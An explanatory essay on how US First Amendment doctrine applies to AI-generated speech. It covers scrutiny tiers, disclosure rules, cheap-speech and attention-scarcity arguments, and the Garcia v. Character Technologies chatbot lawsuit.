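# Free Speech Law and Machine-Generated Speech

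## How courts test laws that restrict or compel speech

Free speech law in the United States consists of rules that judges have developed from the First Amendment's ban on laws "abridging the freedom of speech." The ban applies to the federal government and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, to the states. Private companies are not bound by it, so a social network may delete a post that the government could not ban.

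State legislatures have begun to regulate machine-generated speech, which is text, audio or imagery that an AI system produces. Mei (2026) surveys these statutes in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*. Some require websites to remove nonconsensual sexual images, some target deceptive chatbots or election interference, and others make companies disclose how they train their systems or rank what users see. Mei concludes that AI output is mostly protected speech, regardless of the harm it causes, and that courts will probably strike down laws telling platforms how to moderate content. Courts will judge these statutes using tests developed for human speakers, and the choice of test often decides the case.

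### Coverage and protection

A judge who hears a free speech claim first asks whether the government is regulating speech at all, a question known as coverage. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a guide for members of Congress, lists written and spoken words, photographs, videos and video games as covered, along with creating and distributing them. Conduct can also be covered if it carries a message that onlookers would probably understand, as burning a flag in protest does. Most conduct carries no such message, and a law against it usually needs only a conceivable reason, a standard called rational-basis review.

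First Amendment coverage is different from protection. If the First Amendment covers a pamphlet, a court must test any law that restricts it, but the law may still pass. People on both sides of the AI disputes confuse the two. A company may still be sued over its chatbot's output after proving that the output is speech, and proof that the output is harmful does not take it outside the First Amendment. Judges have yet to settle whether the First Amendment covers chatbot output. Christian Dobson Santiago, in *The Listener's First Amendment*, would base coverage on the listener's own right to receive speech, whatever rights the speaker has.

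Governments often try to avoid these tests by classifying speech as something else. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), Colorado had barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and it defended the ban as a regulation of medical treatment. Kaley Chiles, the counselor who sued, only talks with her clients. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices, held that her talk was speech however the state labeled it. He contrasted the Colorado law with an ordinance against outdoor fires, which a city may enforce even against someone burning a flag because it applies to every fire regardless of the message. A state that describes a rule about a chatbot's words as a product-safety rule should expect courts to ask whether the rule covers anything besides the words.

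### Content, viewpoint and volume

A town that bans talk about elections over loudspeakers in its park has passed a content-based law, one that applies because of what the speaker says. If it bans only criticism of the mayor, the law is also viewpoint-based, because it takes a side. If it limits the volume of all loudspeakers, whatever the message, the law is content-neutral.

Content-based laws face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that its law is the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. A town's ban on talking about elections in a park would fail this test. Even if keeping the park quiet were a compelling interest, the town could do so by limiting volume, without restricting what people talk about. The Supreme Court has accepted national security and the well-being of children as compelling interests, at least in some settings, so governments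 tend to lose because a less restrictive law would work. A ban on criticizing the mayor would be even less likely to survive because it is based on viewpoint, and judges sometimes strike down such laws without applying strict scrutiny.

The volume cap gets intermediate scrutiny and would probably survive. The model case is *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), in which the Supreme Court upheld New York City's control of concert volume at a Central Park bandshell. Under this test, the government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing a message, and it may not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires. Rules about time, place or manner must also leave speakers other good ways to reach their audience. The government does not have to choose the rule that restricts speech least.

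Both tests also require evidence of a real problem. The Congressional Research Service explains that, for preventive laws, the government must show that the problem is serious and that its remedy will materially help. This makes it harder to defend laws based on forecasts of how synthetic media will affect the next election.

The litigation over H.B. 1181, a 2023 Texas law, shows how much the choice of test matters. The law requires commercial websites to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of their material is sexual content harmful to minors. A federal trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked it, partly because the state could instead encourage parents to install filtering software. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Texas, applied rational-basis review and let the law stand. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the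 U.S. Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that strict scrutiny obviously applied, since the burden on adults depended on the content of the speech (quoted in Howe, 2025, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*).

The statute was the same at every stage of the case. The majority chose intermediate scrutiny because laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, and applying it would have cast doubt on the in-person age checks that shops have long made. This is partly an argument from the result, and it makes the tiers of scrutiny look less mechanical than their names suggest. The ruling may not extend far beyond sexual material, though, because that is the one kind of speech the Constitution protects for adults but not for minors.

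### Speech outside protection

A few kinds of speech get little or no protection, and *Paxton* lists obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech that forms part of a crime. Obscenity is a narrow class of sexual material that is patently offensive and lacks serious value. Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation, fraud is deception for gain, and incitement is speech intended and likely to cause imminent lawbreaking. A legislature may generally punish any of these if it has a rational basis.

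It is hard to add to the list of unprotected categories of speech. Judges look for a long historical tradition of regulation and refuse to create new categories by weighing a type of speech's harm to society against its benefits. The Supreme Court had called that method "startling and dangerous," according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). In *Chiles*, Colorado's argument from historical tradition failed, partly because no state had adopted a counselor-licensing bill before 1976. Deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images or recordings of people doing or saying things they did not, are much newer than that. A legislature that wants to ban them without facing strict scrutiny has to fit its ban within an old category. Even then, it may not favor some subjects over others. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the justices struck down an ordinance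 against "fighting words," an unprotected category of provocative insult, because it covered only insults about race, religion and a few other subjects.

Lying, by itself, is not on the list of unprotected categories of speech. The Stolen Valor Act made it a crime to claim falsely to have received a military medal, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 2012 in *United States v. Alvarez*. According to the Court's official summary, the Act "targets falsity and nothing more," whereas defamation and fraud combine a falsehood with a harm that the law recognizes. Six of the nine justices voted to strike down the Act, but they disagreed on the test. National Review reported that four applied strict scrutiny and two applied a form of intermediate scrutiny, so no opinion had a majority. Congress then rewrote the Act to cover only people who lie about their service to obtain money, property or some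 other tangible benefit, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia.

Drafters of deepfake laws face the same choice Congress faced. They can ban false depictions as such and defend the ban under a test the Court never agreed on, or they can add an element of harm or gain and accept that the law will not cover many deceptive videos.

### Advertising and compelled disclosure

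Commercial speech, which is mostly advertising, has some constitutional protection, but less than fully protected speech. The governing case is *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission* (1980), which arose after New York's utility regulator banned an electric company from promoting the use of electricity. Under the *Central Hudson* test, the government may prohibit advertising that is misleading or promotes something illegal. To restrict any other advertising, it must show that it has a substantial interest and that the restriction directly advances that interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Courts have since relaxed the last requirement to a reasonable fit between the restriction and the interest. The ban served New York's substantial interest in saving energy, but the Supreme Court struck it down because it also barred advertisements for devices that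 would have used power more efficiently.

Laws that compel speech ordinarily face strict scrutiny because a legislature that writes the message has regulated content, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. Applied without exception, that rule would endanger many warning labels, but the U.S. Supreme Court made an exception in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device. He told them they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but not that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission.

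The *Zauderer* test lets a government require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own goods or services. The requirement must be reasonably related to preventing deception (some courts accept other purposes) and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most disclosure laws that qualify for the test.

Fewer disclosure requirements now qualify for the lenient *Zauderer* test. California required licensed clinics that counsel women against abortion to post a notice telling clients how to obtain state-subsidized services, including abortion. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), or *NIFLA*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice concerned services that the state offered and the clinics did not, and because abortion is a controversial topic. The second reason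 has caused more trouble than the first. *The Demise of Zauderer* (2019), a law review article, observes that courts applying *Zauderer* had often asked only whether the disclosure was true, while under *NIFLA* even an indisputable fact can fall outside the lenient test.

Later cases partly support that reading. In 2019 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld a city's requirement that shops warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets. People disputed the danger, but the court found that the warning did not make retailers take sides in a heated political dispute. Courts have since struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, reasoning that scientific debate was enough to make the warnings controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that judges also disagree about what happens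 when a disclosure fails *Zauderer*. Some then apply *Central Hudson*, while a minority would limit *Zauderer* to correcting misleading advertisements.

"Demise" overstates what has happened to the exception for factual, noncontroversial disclosure in commercial speech. In *Chiles* the justices restated the exception and counted it among the rules with a long historical tradition. But companies can now dispute whether a required disclosure is "noncontroversial," and a law that asks them for judgments about risk or bias gives them grounds to do so.

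*Zauderer*'s limit on "unduly burdensome" disclosure requirements may matter as much when machines produce the speech. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws requiring large social media platforms to explain to users why they had removed a post. The Eleventh Circuit, which hears appeals from Florida, found that explaining millions of decisions a day was likely too heavy a burden under *Zauderer*. The Fifth Circuit, reviewing the Texas law, disagreed because the platforms already ran a complaints process and needed only to expand it. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside both rulings for other reasons, without resolving the disagreement. The same question will arise under any law that requires a label on every item an AI system generates.

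### Two meanings of scarcity

American judges once allowed much heavier regulation of broadcasting than of other media because usable radio frequencies are scarce. Stations that share a frequency interfere with each other, so the government licenses them. In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine, which required broadcasters to air both sides of public issues, and declared the rights of viewers and listeners "paramount" over those of broadcasters.

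The Court has largely limited the reasoning of *Red Lion* to broadcasting. In *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), it struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that criticized them. The law's defenders argued that a few owners had come to control the press and shut the public out. The justices took this concern seriously but held that the state could not override an editor's choice of what to print. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), a challenge to federal limits on indecent material online, they refused to treat the internet like broadcasting because anyone with a connection could publish there. Mei sees these cases as part of a shift since the 1970s from protecting the circulation of information to protecting the autonomy of whoever does the editing. Whether or not the shift is as steady as Mei describes, *Red Lion* offers little help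 to a government that wants to regulate AI output, because that output is not scarce.

Scarcity can also refer more loosely to a shortage of speakers. Much of the case law dates from a time when reaching the public took a printing press, a transmitter or hours of handing out leaflets. Speakers were few, the state could silence them one by one, and judges could assume that more speech was a gain. No test lists this assumption as an element, so disproving it does not by itself win a case. It matters more as a reason for having the tests, which is why some scholars claim that attention scarcity, a shortage of audience time rather than of speakers, has made the doctrine obsolete.

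Justice Kagan's majority opinion in *Moody* describes how much online speech has grown since *Reno*. Some 40 million people used the internet then. Facebook and YouTube now have more than two billion users each, and Facebook's users share over 100 billion messages a day. Kagan did not conclude that this growth allows the state to manage online speech. Texas had barred the largest platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and it defended the rule as a way to balance the mix of opinions people see. Kagan wrote that this aim was not a valid government interest, so the rule would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny as applied to the platforms' main feeds. A limit on the quantity of speech, regardless of the opinions expressed, would be easier to defend.

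### Early rulings and whole-law challenges

Many of the rulings on AI and speech come at the start of a lawsuit, when a company or a user asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks a law while the case goes on. The party asking must show that it will probably win and that it would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. In speech cases the likelihood of winning matters most, because courts treat even a short loss of speech as irreparable. The ruling only predicts how the case will end, so a refusal does not mean that the law is valid. Two courts refused Chiles her injunction, but the Supreme Court found that they had used the wrong test and sent the case back for them to apply strict scrutiny. SCOTUSblog, a news site that covers the Court, read the opinion as a strong hint that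 the ban she challenged would fail, though the justices did not say so.

It also matters how much of a law the plaintiff attacks. In an as-applied challenge, the plaintiff argues that the law is unconstitutional when applied to what they do or want to do. In a facial challenge, the plaintiff attacks the law as a whole. *Moody* was a facial challenge to Florida and Texas laws, brought by NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube. The arguments in the lower courts were about the platforms' main feeds.

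The justices held that this was too narrow. To strike down a whole law on free speech grounds, a court must work out everything the law covers, decide which applications are unconstitutional, and find that these substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. Nobody had asked whether the two statutes reached Gmail's filtering of incoming mail, customer reviews on the shopping site Etsy, or payments between friends on Venmo. The Court sent both cases back.

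In a 2025 Fifth Circuit appeal, a state attorney general challenged another NetChoice injunction partly by arguing that the trial judge had skipped the analysis *Moody* requires. AI statutes are open to the same objection, since a definition of "generative AI" can cover photo editors and customer-service bots as easily as deepfake tools. A developer can avoid this analysis by challenging the law only as applied to its own product, but a win then normally protects only that developer, and the state can keep enforcing the law against everyone else.

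## Cheap speech and scarce attention

The best-known argument that American free speech doctrine is out of date rests on an idea from outside the law. In a 1971 talk about designing organizations, Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so a world rich in information is short of attention and has to ration it.

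Simon thought that recipients bore most of the cost of information. He urged friends to work out what *The New York Times* cost them, including their reading time. The answer usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel, according to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). He also described a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind during eventful periods. The ministry bought much faster printers, but apparently nobody asked whether officials could read everything they printed.

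Simon wanted organizations to build filters, and did not conclude that the law should limit speakers. He trusted ordinary defenses against overload, such as his father's rule never to sign anything in front of a salesman. Martin Shubik, who spoke on the same panel, worried more. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes him as saying that one can easily swindle unwary shareholders by giving them financial details and footnotes they do not understand. This tactic is hard for the law to address, because defamation and fraud mostly depend on a false or misleading statement, and a sender can also overwhelm people with true ones.

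### Volokh's forecast

When Eugene Volokh wrote *Cheap Speech and What It Will Do* (1995), publishing and broadcasting were so expensive that the rich and the popular dominated public debate. Some scholars wanted to adapt free speech law to correct this. Volokh replied that the bias came from the expense of speaking, which computer networks would soon greatly reduce.

Volokh predicted that people would pick songs from a database of nearly all recorded music, read books on electronic devices, order television programs on demand and assemble their own newspapers. He expected newspapers to lose their classified advertising, which had supplied 40 percent of their advertising revenue in the late 1980s. Most of this came true. In the abstract of a 2018 article, posted on Election Law Blog, the election law scholar Richard Hasen credits Volokh with foreseeing services like Spotify and Netflix, handheld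 tablets and the demise of newspaper classifieds. Volokh also expected an overload of new material, most of it junk, and thought audiences would rely on reviewers to sort it.

Volokh was optimistic that cheap speech would bring the facts closer to First Amendment theory. Judges had long reasoned that truth tends to win in open competition, that the answer to bad speech is better speech, and that offended people can look away. While speech was expensive, these assumptions were often false, since a poor speaker could not answer a rich one. Volokh wrote that the Supreme Court had "created a First Amendment for the electronic age" during the age of print.

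Volokh allowed for some exceptions, and one bears directly on machine-generated speech. Although he was enthusiastic about cheap speech, he accepted in 1995 that a fall in the cost of sending messages could justify new limits on them. The Court had treated throwing away unwanted mail as an acceptable burden on householders, but the cost of mailing limited how much arrived. Once email was nearly free, Volokh thought, the law might have to hold back the "tidal waves of unsolicited mail" that cost had held back before. He called this a small change that left the basic rules alone.

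Volokh would not go much further, because he judged the dangers of content regulation to be greater than those of bad speech. He did expect cheap speech to help extremists, spread falsehoods and leave Americans with fewer shared facts, and he expected calls to change the law as a result. Kansas City was an early example of how this might happen. The city had required its cable company to provide a public-access channel, but when the Ku Klux Klan planned a show, the city let the company shut down the whole channel. A court later overturned that decision.

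His forecast was most wrong about intermediaries. He expected publishers, record labels and broadcasters to lose control over what people said and heard. If one online service refused to carry gangsta rap, he thought, another would start up to sell it. He left out electronic bulletin boards and other interactive media for lack of space, and their successors, the social networks, gave intermediaries control again. In *The Return to Intermediary Control*, part of a 2021 article, he wrote that the people running Facebook, Google and Twitter held a huge share of the control once divided among many editors and broadcasters.

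The same article, *What Cheap Speech Has Done*, describes a harm that he had barely touched on in 1995. The old press owners had money and reputations to protect, but a person with no assets who posts lies about a former lover has neither, so suing is usually pointless. Courts have responded with injunctions against libel, which they can enforce with jail. Prosecutors still bring perhaps twenty to thirty criminal libel cases a year in the dozen or so states with such laws. AI-generated lies will present the same difficulty whenever the person who spreads them is poor or anonymous.

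Volokh writes that government regulation, high cost, or private intermediaries can control public speech, or it can go largely uncontrolled. Modern First Amendment law mostly rules out regulation, and the internet has removed much of the cost. People who cannot accept uncontrolled speech therefore press the platforms to control it.

### Wu's case against the doctrine

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same fall in costs. *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* (2017) begins by recounting how courts did little with the First Amendment until after the federal government prosecuted opponents of the First World War, among them the socialist leader Eugene Debs, for what they said. The judges who then built the modern doctrine were reacting to those prosecutions. They did not address the government's wartime propaganda agency, which had more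 than 150,000 employees and which Wu thinks probably influenced wartime speech more than the prosecutions did.

According to Wu, the doctrine that came out of this period assumes that few people will go to the trouble of speaking publicly, that listeners have time to consider what those few say, and that the main danger is a government that punishes speakers. He argues that all three assumptions have failed. The internet made speakers plentiful, companies that sell advertising now compete for the audience's time, and governments have learned to control debate without arresting anyone.

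Most of Wu's evidence concerns these newer methods of control. Arresting an obscure dissident draws attention to the dissident, so it often works better to bury the dissident's speech under other speech, a tactic Wu calls flooding or reverse censorship. His main example comes from Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year. Most of the comments praise the country and its revolutionary history to change the subject, rather than argue with critics.

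The other tactic Wu describes is the troll army, a mob that harasses critics until they fall silent. The Russian government pioneered it. Wu also cites American commentators who received death threats, or doctored images of their families, after criticizing Donald Trump.

Existing doctrine hardly touches either tactic. A private mob cannot violate the First Amendment, and courts treat official propaganda as the government's own speech.

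Wu tentatively proposes holding officials responsible under the First Amendment when they direct, fund or encourage private attacks on their critics. Courts have already moved in this direction. In *Paige v. Coyner* (2010), the Sixth Circuit let a woman sue a state official who had complained to her employer after she spoke against a highway project, since it was foreseeable that the employer would fire her. Wu also suggests that prosecutors use stalking and threat laws against trolls, and that platforms be barred from knowingly taking foreign governments' money to influence American elections.

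More ambitiously, he suggests laws that would make large platforms police fake users, remove propaganda bots and promote robust debate. Courts would have to give "wide latitude" to measures that serve listeners. He rejects treating platforms as arms of the state, because a platform bound by the First Amendment might be unable even to filter spam. He also dislikes a fairness doctrine for social media, though he thinks Congress should have the power to try one.

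Wu's essay complains that the First Amendment does not stop governments from flooding and trolling, and that it may stop legislatures from acting against flooders and trolls. Courts would have to expand the amendment to fix the first problem and relax it to fix the second. His evidence is stronger for the first complaint. Much of it comes from China, Russia and Turkey, where the First Amendment does not apply, and he predicts constitutional challenges to new American laws without naming an anti-flooding law that a court had struck down. The second complaint matters more for AI legislation.

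### Hasen on elections

Hasen took Volokh's phrase as the title of his 2022 book, *Cheap Speech*, and used it to mean speech that is often worth little as well as inexpensive to produce. He had argued in the 2018 article that the collapse of costs weakened local newspapers and political parties, which used to steady American politics. The book is mainly about whether voters can still find reliable information and accept the results of elections. *How Cheap Speech Underserves and Overheats Democracy*, an essay in the *UC Davis Law Review*, likewise argues that cheap speech has in important ways "failed democracy."

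Hasen's remedies are narrower than Wu's. He would ban false statements about when, where and how to vote, require labels on altered video, and make buyers of online political ads disclose who they are. He would leave most other false campaign speech to rebuttal and to public pressure on the platforms. His narrower rules are easier to defend in court, because a judge can determine whether a message gave the wrong election date much more easily than whether a platform promoted healthy debate.

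### Who should ration attention

Wu would let Congress try to restore something like the media environment of the 1950s. Volokh pointed out in 2021 that people complained bitterly about the old system. The journalist A.J. Liebling wrote in 1960 that freedom of the press "is guaranteed only to those who own one." Editors kept out cranks and hoaxes, but also much that was good. People who never had access to a press gained the most from cheap speech, and they would be the first to lose if speech became expensive again, because rich speakers can buy attention under any system.

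Filters can also ration attention without any law. In 1996 a mass-email company argued that AOL's new spam filters violated the First Amendment, and it lost because AOL is not the government. Reputation has a similar effect when readers return to sources they have come to trust. But the companies that run the largest filters also sell their users' attention to advertisers, as Wu stresses, so they have reason to favor whatever keeps people watching. A company that removes spam efficiently may therefore still promote an engaging falsehood.

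The strongest objection to new laws is that a government with the power to ration attention will favor itself. In a response to Wu that the Knight First Amendment Institute also published, one critic wrote that he "misses a fundamental reality," because the problems he identifies are critical only because the First Amendment has worked so well against older ones. Later events suggest that Wu dismissed direct state pressure too early. Mei lists actions the Trump administration took in 2025, including barring the Associated Press from press events for refusing to use the administration's preferred place names and starting deportation proceedings against lawful immigrants over their online speech. Under a law requiring platforms to promote healthy debate, officials like these would decide what counts as healthy. A numerical cap on messages would give them less discretion, although they could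 still enforce it selectively.

### Circulation and editorial autonomy

Mei blames the Supreme Court's choices more than technology. From the 1940s to the 1970s, in Mei's account, the justices protected the circulation of information. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), they held that Alabama could not use trespass law to punish a Jehovah's Witness for handing out pamphlets in a company-owned town. In *Smith v. California* (1959), they sided with a bookseller convicted without proof that he knew a book in his shop was obscene. Booksellers who feared such convictions would stock only books they had inspected. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), they stopped a Rhode Island commission from intimidating a distributor with official notices about "objectionable" titles.

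Mei argues that from the 1970s the Court turned to protecting editorial autonomy, or control over what one publishes and what messages one appears to endorse. *Tornillo*, the newspaper case, is the main example. Others are *Hurley* (1995), which let the organizers of a Boston parade exclude a gay, lesbian and bisexual group, and *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), which let a web designer refuse to make wedding sites for same-sex couples.

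The cases fit this story less neatly than Mei suggests. *Lloyd Corp. v. Tanner* (1972) narrowed the line of cases that began with *Marsh* by letting a shopping mall exclude antiwar leafleters, but it concerned a property owner's rights, not an editor's. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the justices struck down limits on corporate spending in referendums, stressing the speech's "capacity for informing the public," which is an argument about circulation. Two years later, in *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins*, they let California require a private mall to admit students collecting signatures.

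More recent decisions also protect the circulation of speech. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, reasoning that everyone must have access to places where they can speak and listen. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Court relied on *Bantam Books* when it let the NRA sue a New York official for allegedly pressuring insurers to drop it.

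These cases better fit a simpler pattern, in which courts still tend to favor circulation when the state suppresses speech but usually rule against it when the state orders a private publisher or organizer to carry someone else's message. Mei's pessimism is therefore most justified for laws that dictate what platforms host or how they rank it, and *Moody* supports it there. A limit on the people who send machine-generated messages poses a different problem, because it reduces circulation without interfering with editors' choices.

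The attention argument is harder to reconcile with *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994). The Court refused to extend its lenient test for broadcasting to cable television because that test depended on the physical limits of radio, not on dysfunction in the market for speech. Attention scarcity looks much more like market dysfunction, since posts in a crowded feed do not interfere with each other as radio signals do, and all of them remain available to anyone who looks.

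*Turner* also offers legislatures some help. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a rule that made cable systems carry local broadcast stations, and upheld it in 1997. It accepted that the government has an important interest in spreading information from many sources. A legislature worried about speakers being drowned out could cite *Turner* more safely than *Red Lion*.

### Automated cheap speech

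Volokh's 1995 forecast was mainly about cheap distribution. High-quality television still cost between $500,000 and more than $1 million an hour to produce, and he expected this to slow the growth of new programs. Chen's *Cheap Speech Creation* (2021) described how easier tools had since cut the cost of making speech as well. Generative AI removes much of the remaining cost, including the labor of writing. Wu reports that China may pay as many as two million people to post for the Communist Party. If that many people wrote the party's 448 million comments a year, each wrote about 224, which a language model can now produce in minutes.

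Volokh has not concluded that automation calls for a new doctrine. Lemley, Henderson and Volokh argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment should protect AI output mainly because its users have rights to listen and to speak. In the Hoover Institution's *AI And Free Speech*, a conversation with the law professor Jane Bambauer, Volokh compares AI to a camera, which people use to create speech. He also draws on a Cold War case in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring Americans to request communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it. The justices protected the recipients without deciding whether the foreign senders had any rights.

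Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, also thinks that established principles will settle most cases and that restrictions on AI raise serious problems when they affect human speakers or listeners. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) takes the opposite view and warns that protecting AI outputs could have dire consequences for AI safety laws. The disagreement was still unresolved when Evelyn Mary Aswad surveyed it in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (2026).

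The listener's right supports protecting a chatbot's answer to a user's question, but it gives little support to the ten-thousandth automated comment under a news story, which nobody asked for. The sender of that comment has to rely on their own right to speak. Senders have that right, but a content-neutral limit on the number of comments would face only intermediate scrutiny.

### Evidence that floods drown out speech

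A state defending such a limit would still need evidence of a real problem, and post counts do not provide it. Wu infers that flooding works from the figure of 448 million comments, but that figure measures what the Chinese government produces, not what readers missed as a result. Wu also cites Philip Howard's research group at Oxford, which found that Twitter users shared junk news as widely as professional news just before the 2016 presidential election. Sharing is better evidence of attention than posting is, but the junk news may have added to what people read without displacing anything.

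To show displacement, researchers would have to measure audiences. They could track how many people saw independent reports on a subject before and after a burst of automated posts, and compare this with similar subjects that had no burst. They would also need to know whether filters had removed the automated posts before anyone saw them. If human speakers lost part of their audience during the burst and regained it once the platform deleted the automated accounts, that would be strong evidence of displacement. Platforms hold most of the data needed for such a study.

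Estimates of how much online text AI produces depend heavily on what researchers count. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the search-marketing firm Graphite ran detection software on a sample of 65,000 English-language web articles. It classed about half of the newest articles as mainly AI-written, and that share had stopped rising quickly by mid-2024. Ahrefs, another marketing firm, examined 900,000 web pages that were new in April 2025 and found some AI text on 74 percent of them, but only 2.5 percent were entirely AI-written. Liang and colleagues estimated in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) that by late 2024 AI had helped to write up to 24 percent of the text in corporate press releases.

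All three estimates rely on statistical detection, which makes mistakes, and they measure what is published. Graphite also looked at search results and found that humans had written about 86 percent of the articles ranking in Google. On those figures, AI wrote about half of new articles but only about one in seven of those that ranked.

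## Garcia v. Character Technologies and whether chatbot output is speech

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first American case to test a First Amendment defense for generative AI. An injury suit over a chatbot's replies to one person is usually about what the replies say, so the company can argue that the First Amendment protects them. A limit on the number of automated posts, by contrast, can apply regardless of their content.

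Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide, after months of intimate and sexualized exchanges with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the service, along with its founders and Google. Engineers had built the underlying technology at Google before Character Technologies became a separate company, and Google later licensed it and rehired some of them. Garcia alleged that her son had become addicted to the app, that its design was unsafe for children and that nobody had warned her of the danger.

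Character Technologies asked the federal trial judge in Florida, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. On such a motion, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes two free speech arguments the company made. The first was that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product liability claims against media companies over harmful speech, even when the speech allegedly led a minor to suicide. The second was that Garcia wanted an order to change how the chatbot works, which would violate users' right to receive its output.

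### The order of May 2025

On May 21, 2025, Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the others proceed, including wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Google also remained a defendant.

The judge held that Character Technologies could assert the First Amendment rights of its users, who had a right to receive the chatbots' "speech," according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. But she wrote that she was "not prepared" so early in the case to treat the output itself as speech. In her view, the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots) count as speech. They also had not explained their comparison with video games, which the First Amendment covers.

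The company could therefore assert its users' right to receive speech, even though the court would not yet call the chatbot's output speech, as Christian Dobson Santiago points out in *The Listener's First Amendment*. The two steps are less contradictory than they sound, because the first decides whether the company may raise an argument on its users' behalf and the second decides whether that argument succeeds. The weak part of the ruling is the reason Conway gave for finding the argument unconvincing.

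In his law blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman objects that stringing words together is speech. He writes that a judge could reasonably ask whose speech the chatbot's replies were, but not whether they were speech. He thinks the defendants may have caused some of the confusion themselves. By relying on listeners' rights, they avoided saying who had written the replies. This preserved their ability to deny being publishers in other lawsuits, but it left Conway without an acknowledged author.

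The Supreme Court has protected Maoist propaganda, flag burning and lies about military honors. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns against letting tragic facts lead judges to question whether strings of words are speech at all.

Conway did not hold that chatbot output falls outside the First Amendment. She left the defendants free to raise the argument again once there was evidence, and a district judge's order does not bind other judges. A defendant cannot automatically appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a case. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free speech group FIRE, urged an early appeal, arguing that first rulings on a new medium can become "defaults" for decades. The parties settled in January 2026, around the time Character Technologies settled several similar suits, so no appeals court reviewed the order.

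### Justice Barrett's questions

Conway drew support from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the case about the Florida and Texas social media laws. Justice Kagan's majority opinion had concluded that Facebook's and YouTube's main feeds are expressive, even though the platforms accept nearly all posts, because they decide what to exclude and how to arrange the rest. The majority did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior and apply no content standards of their own.

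Barrett joined that opinion in full and wrote separately about cases it might not reach. If people decide to remove posts backing a candidate and build an algorithm to find them, she wrote, the First Amendment protects that decision even if the software does most of the deleting. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave a language model to work out what that means. She wrote that technology "may attenuate the connection" between what a platform removes and the people whose rights are at stake.

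According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Barrett was one of only five justices to join the majority opinion in full. Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch did not accept the majority's reasoning, so her doubts could decide a later case.

Barrett's questions fit *Garcia* poorly, though. She was discussing platforms that sort posts written by other people, and she left her questions unanswered. They are also about speakers, while Character Technologies was relying on its users' right to read the replies. Doubting that a human chose the words does not rebut that argument. Barrett's first example even helps some chatbot companies, because a developer that decides its product must never praise terrorism, and trains the model accordingly, has made a human decision that software carries out.

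### The machine and its developer

Few people argue that a chatbot has free speech rights of its own. In a footnote, Conway wrote that Character.AI's chatbot is not a "person" under the Bill of Rights. Her wording is close to the Eleventh Circuit's 1983 description of Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners had performed with it on the streets of Augusta, Georgia. Goldman calls the footnote a strawman, because Garcia had sued companies, which have First Amendment rights.

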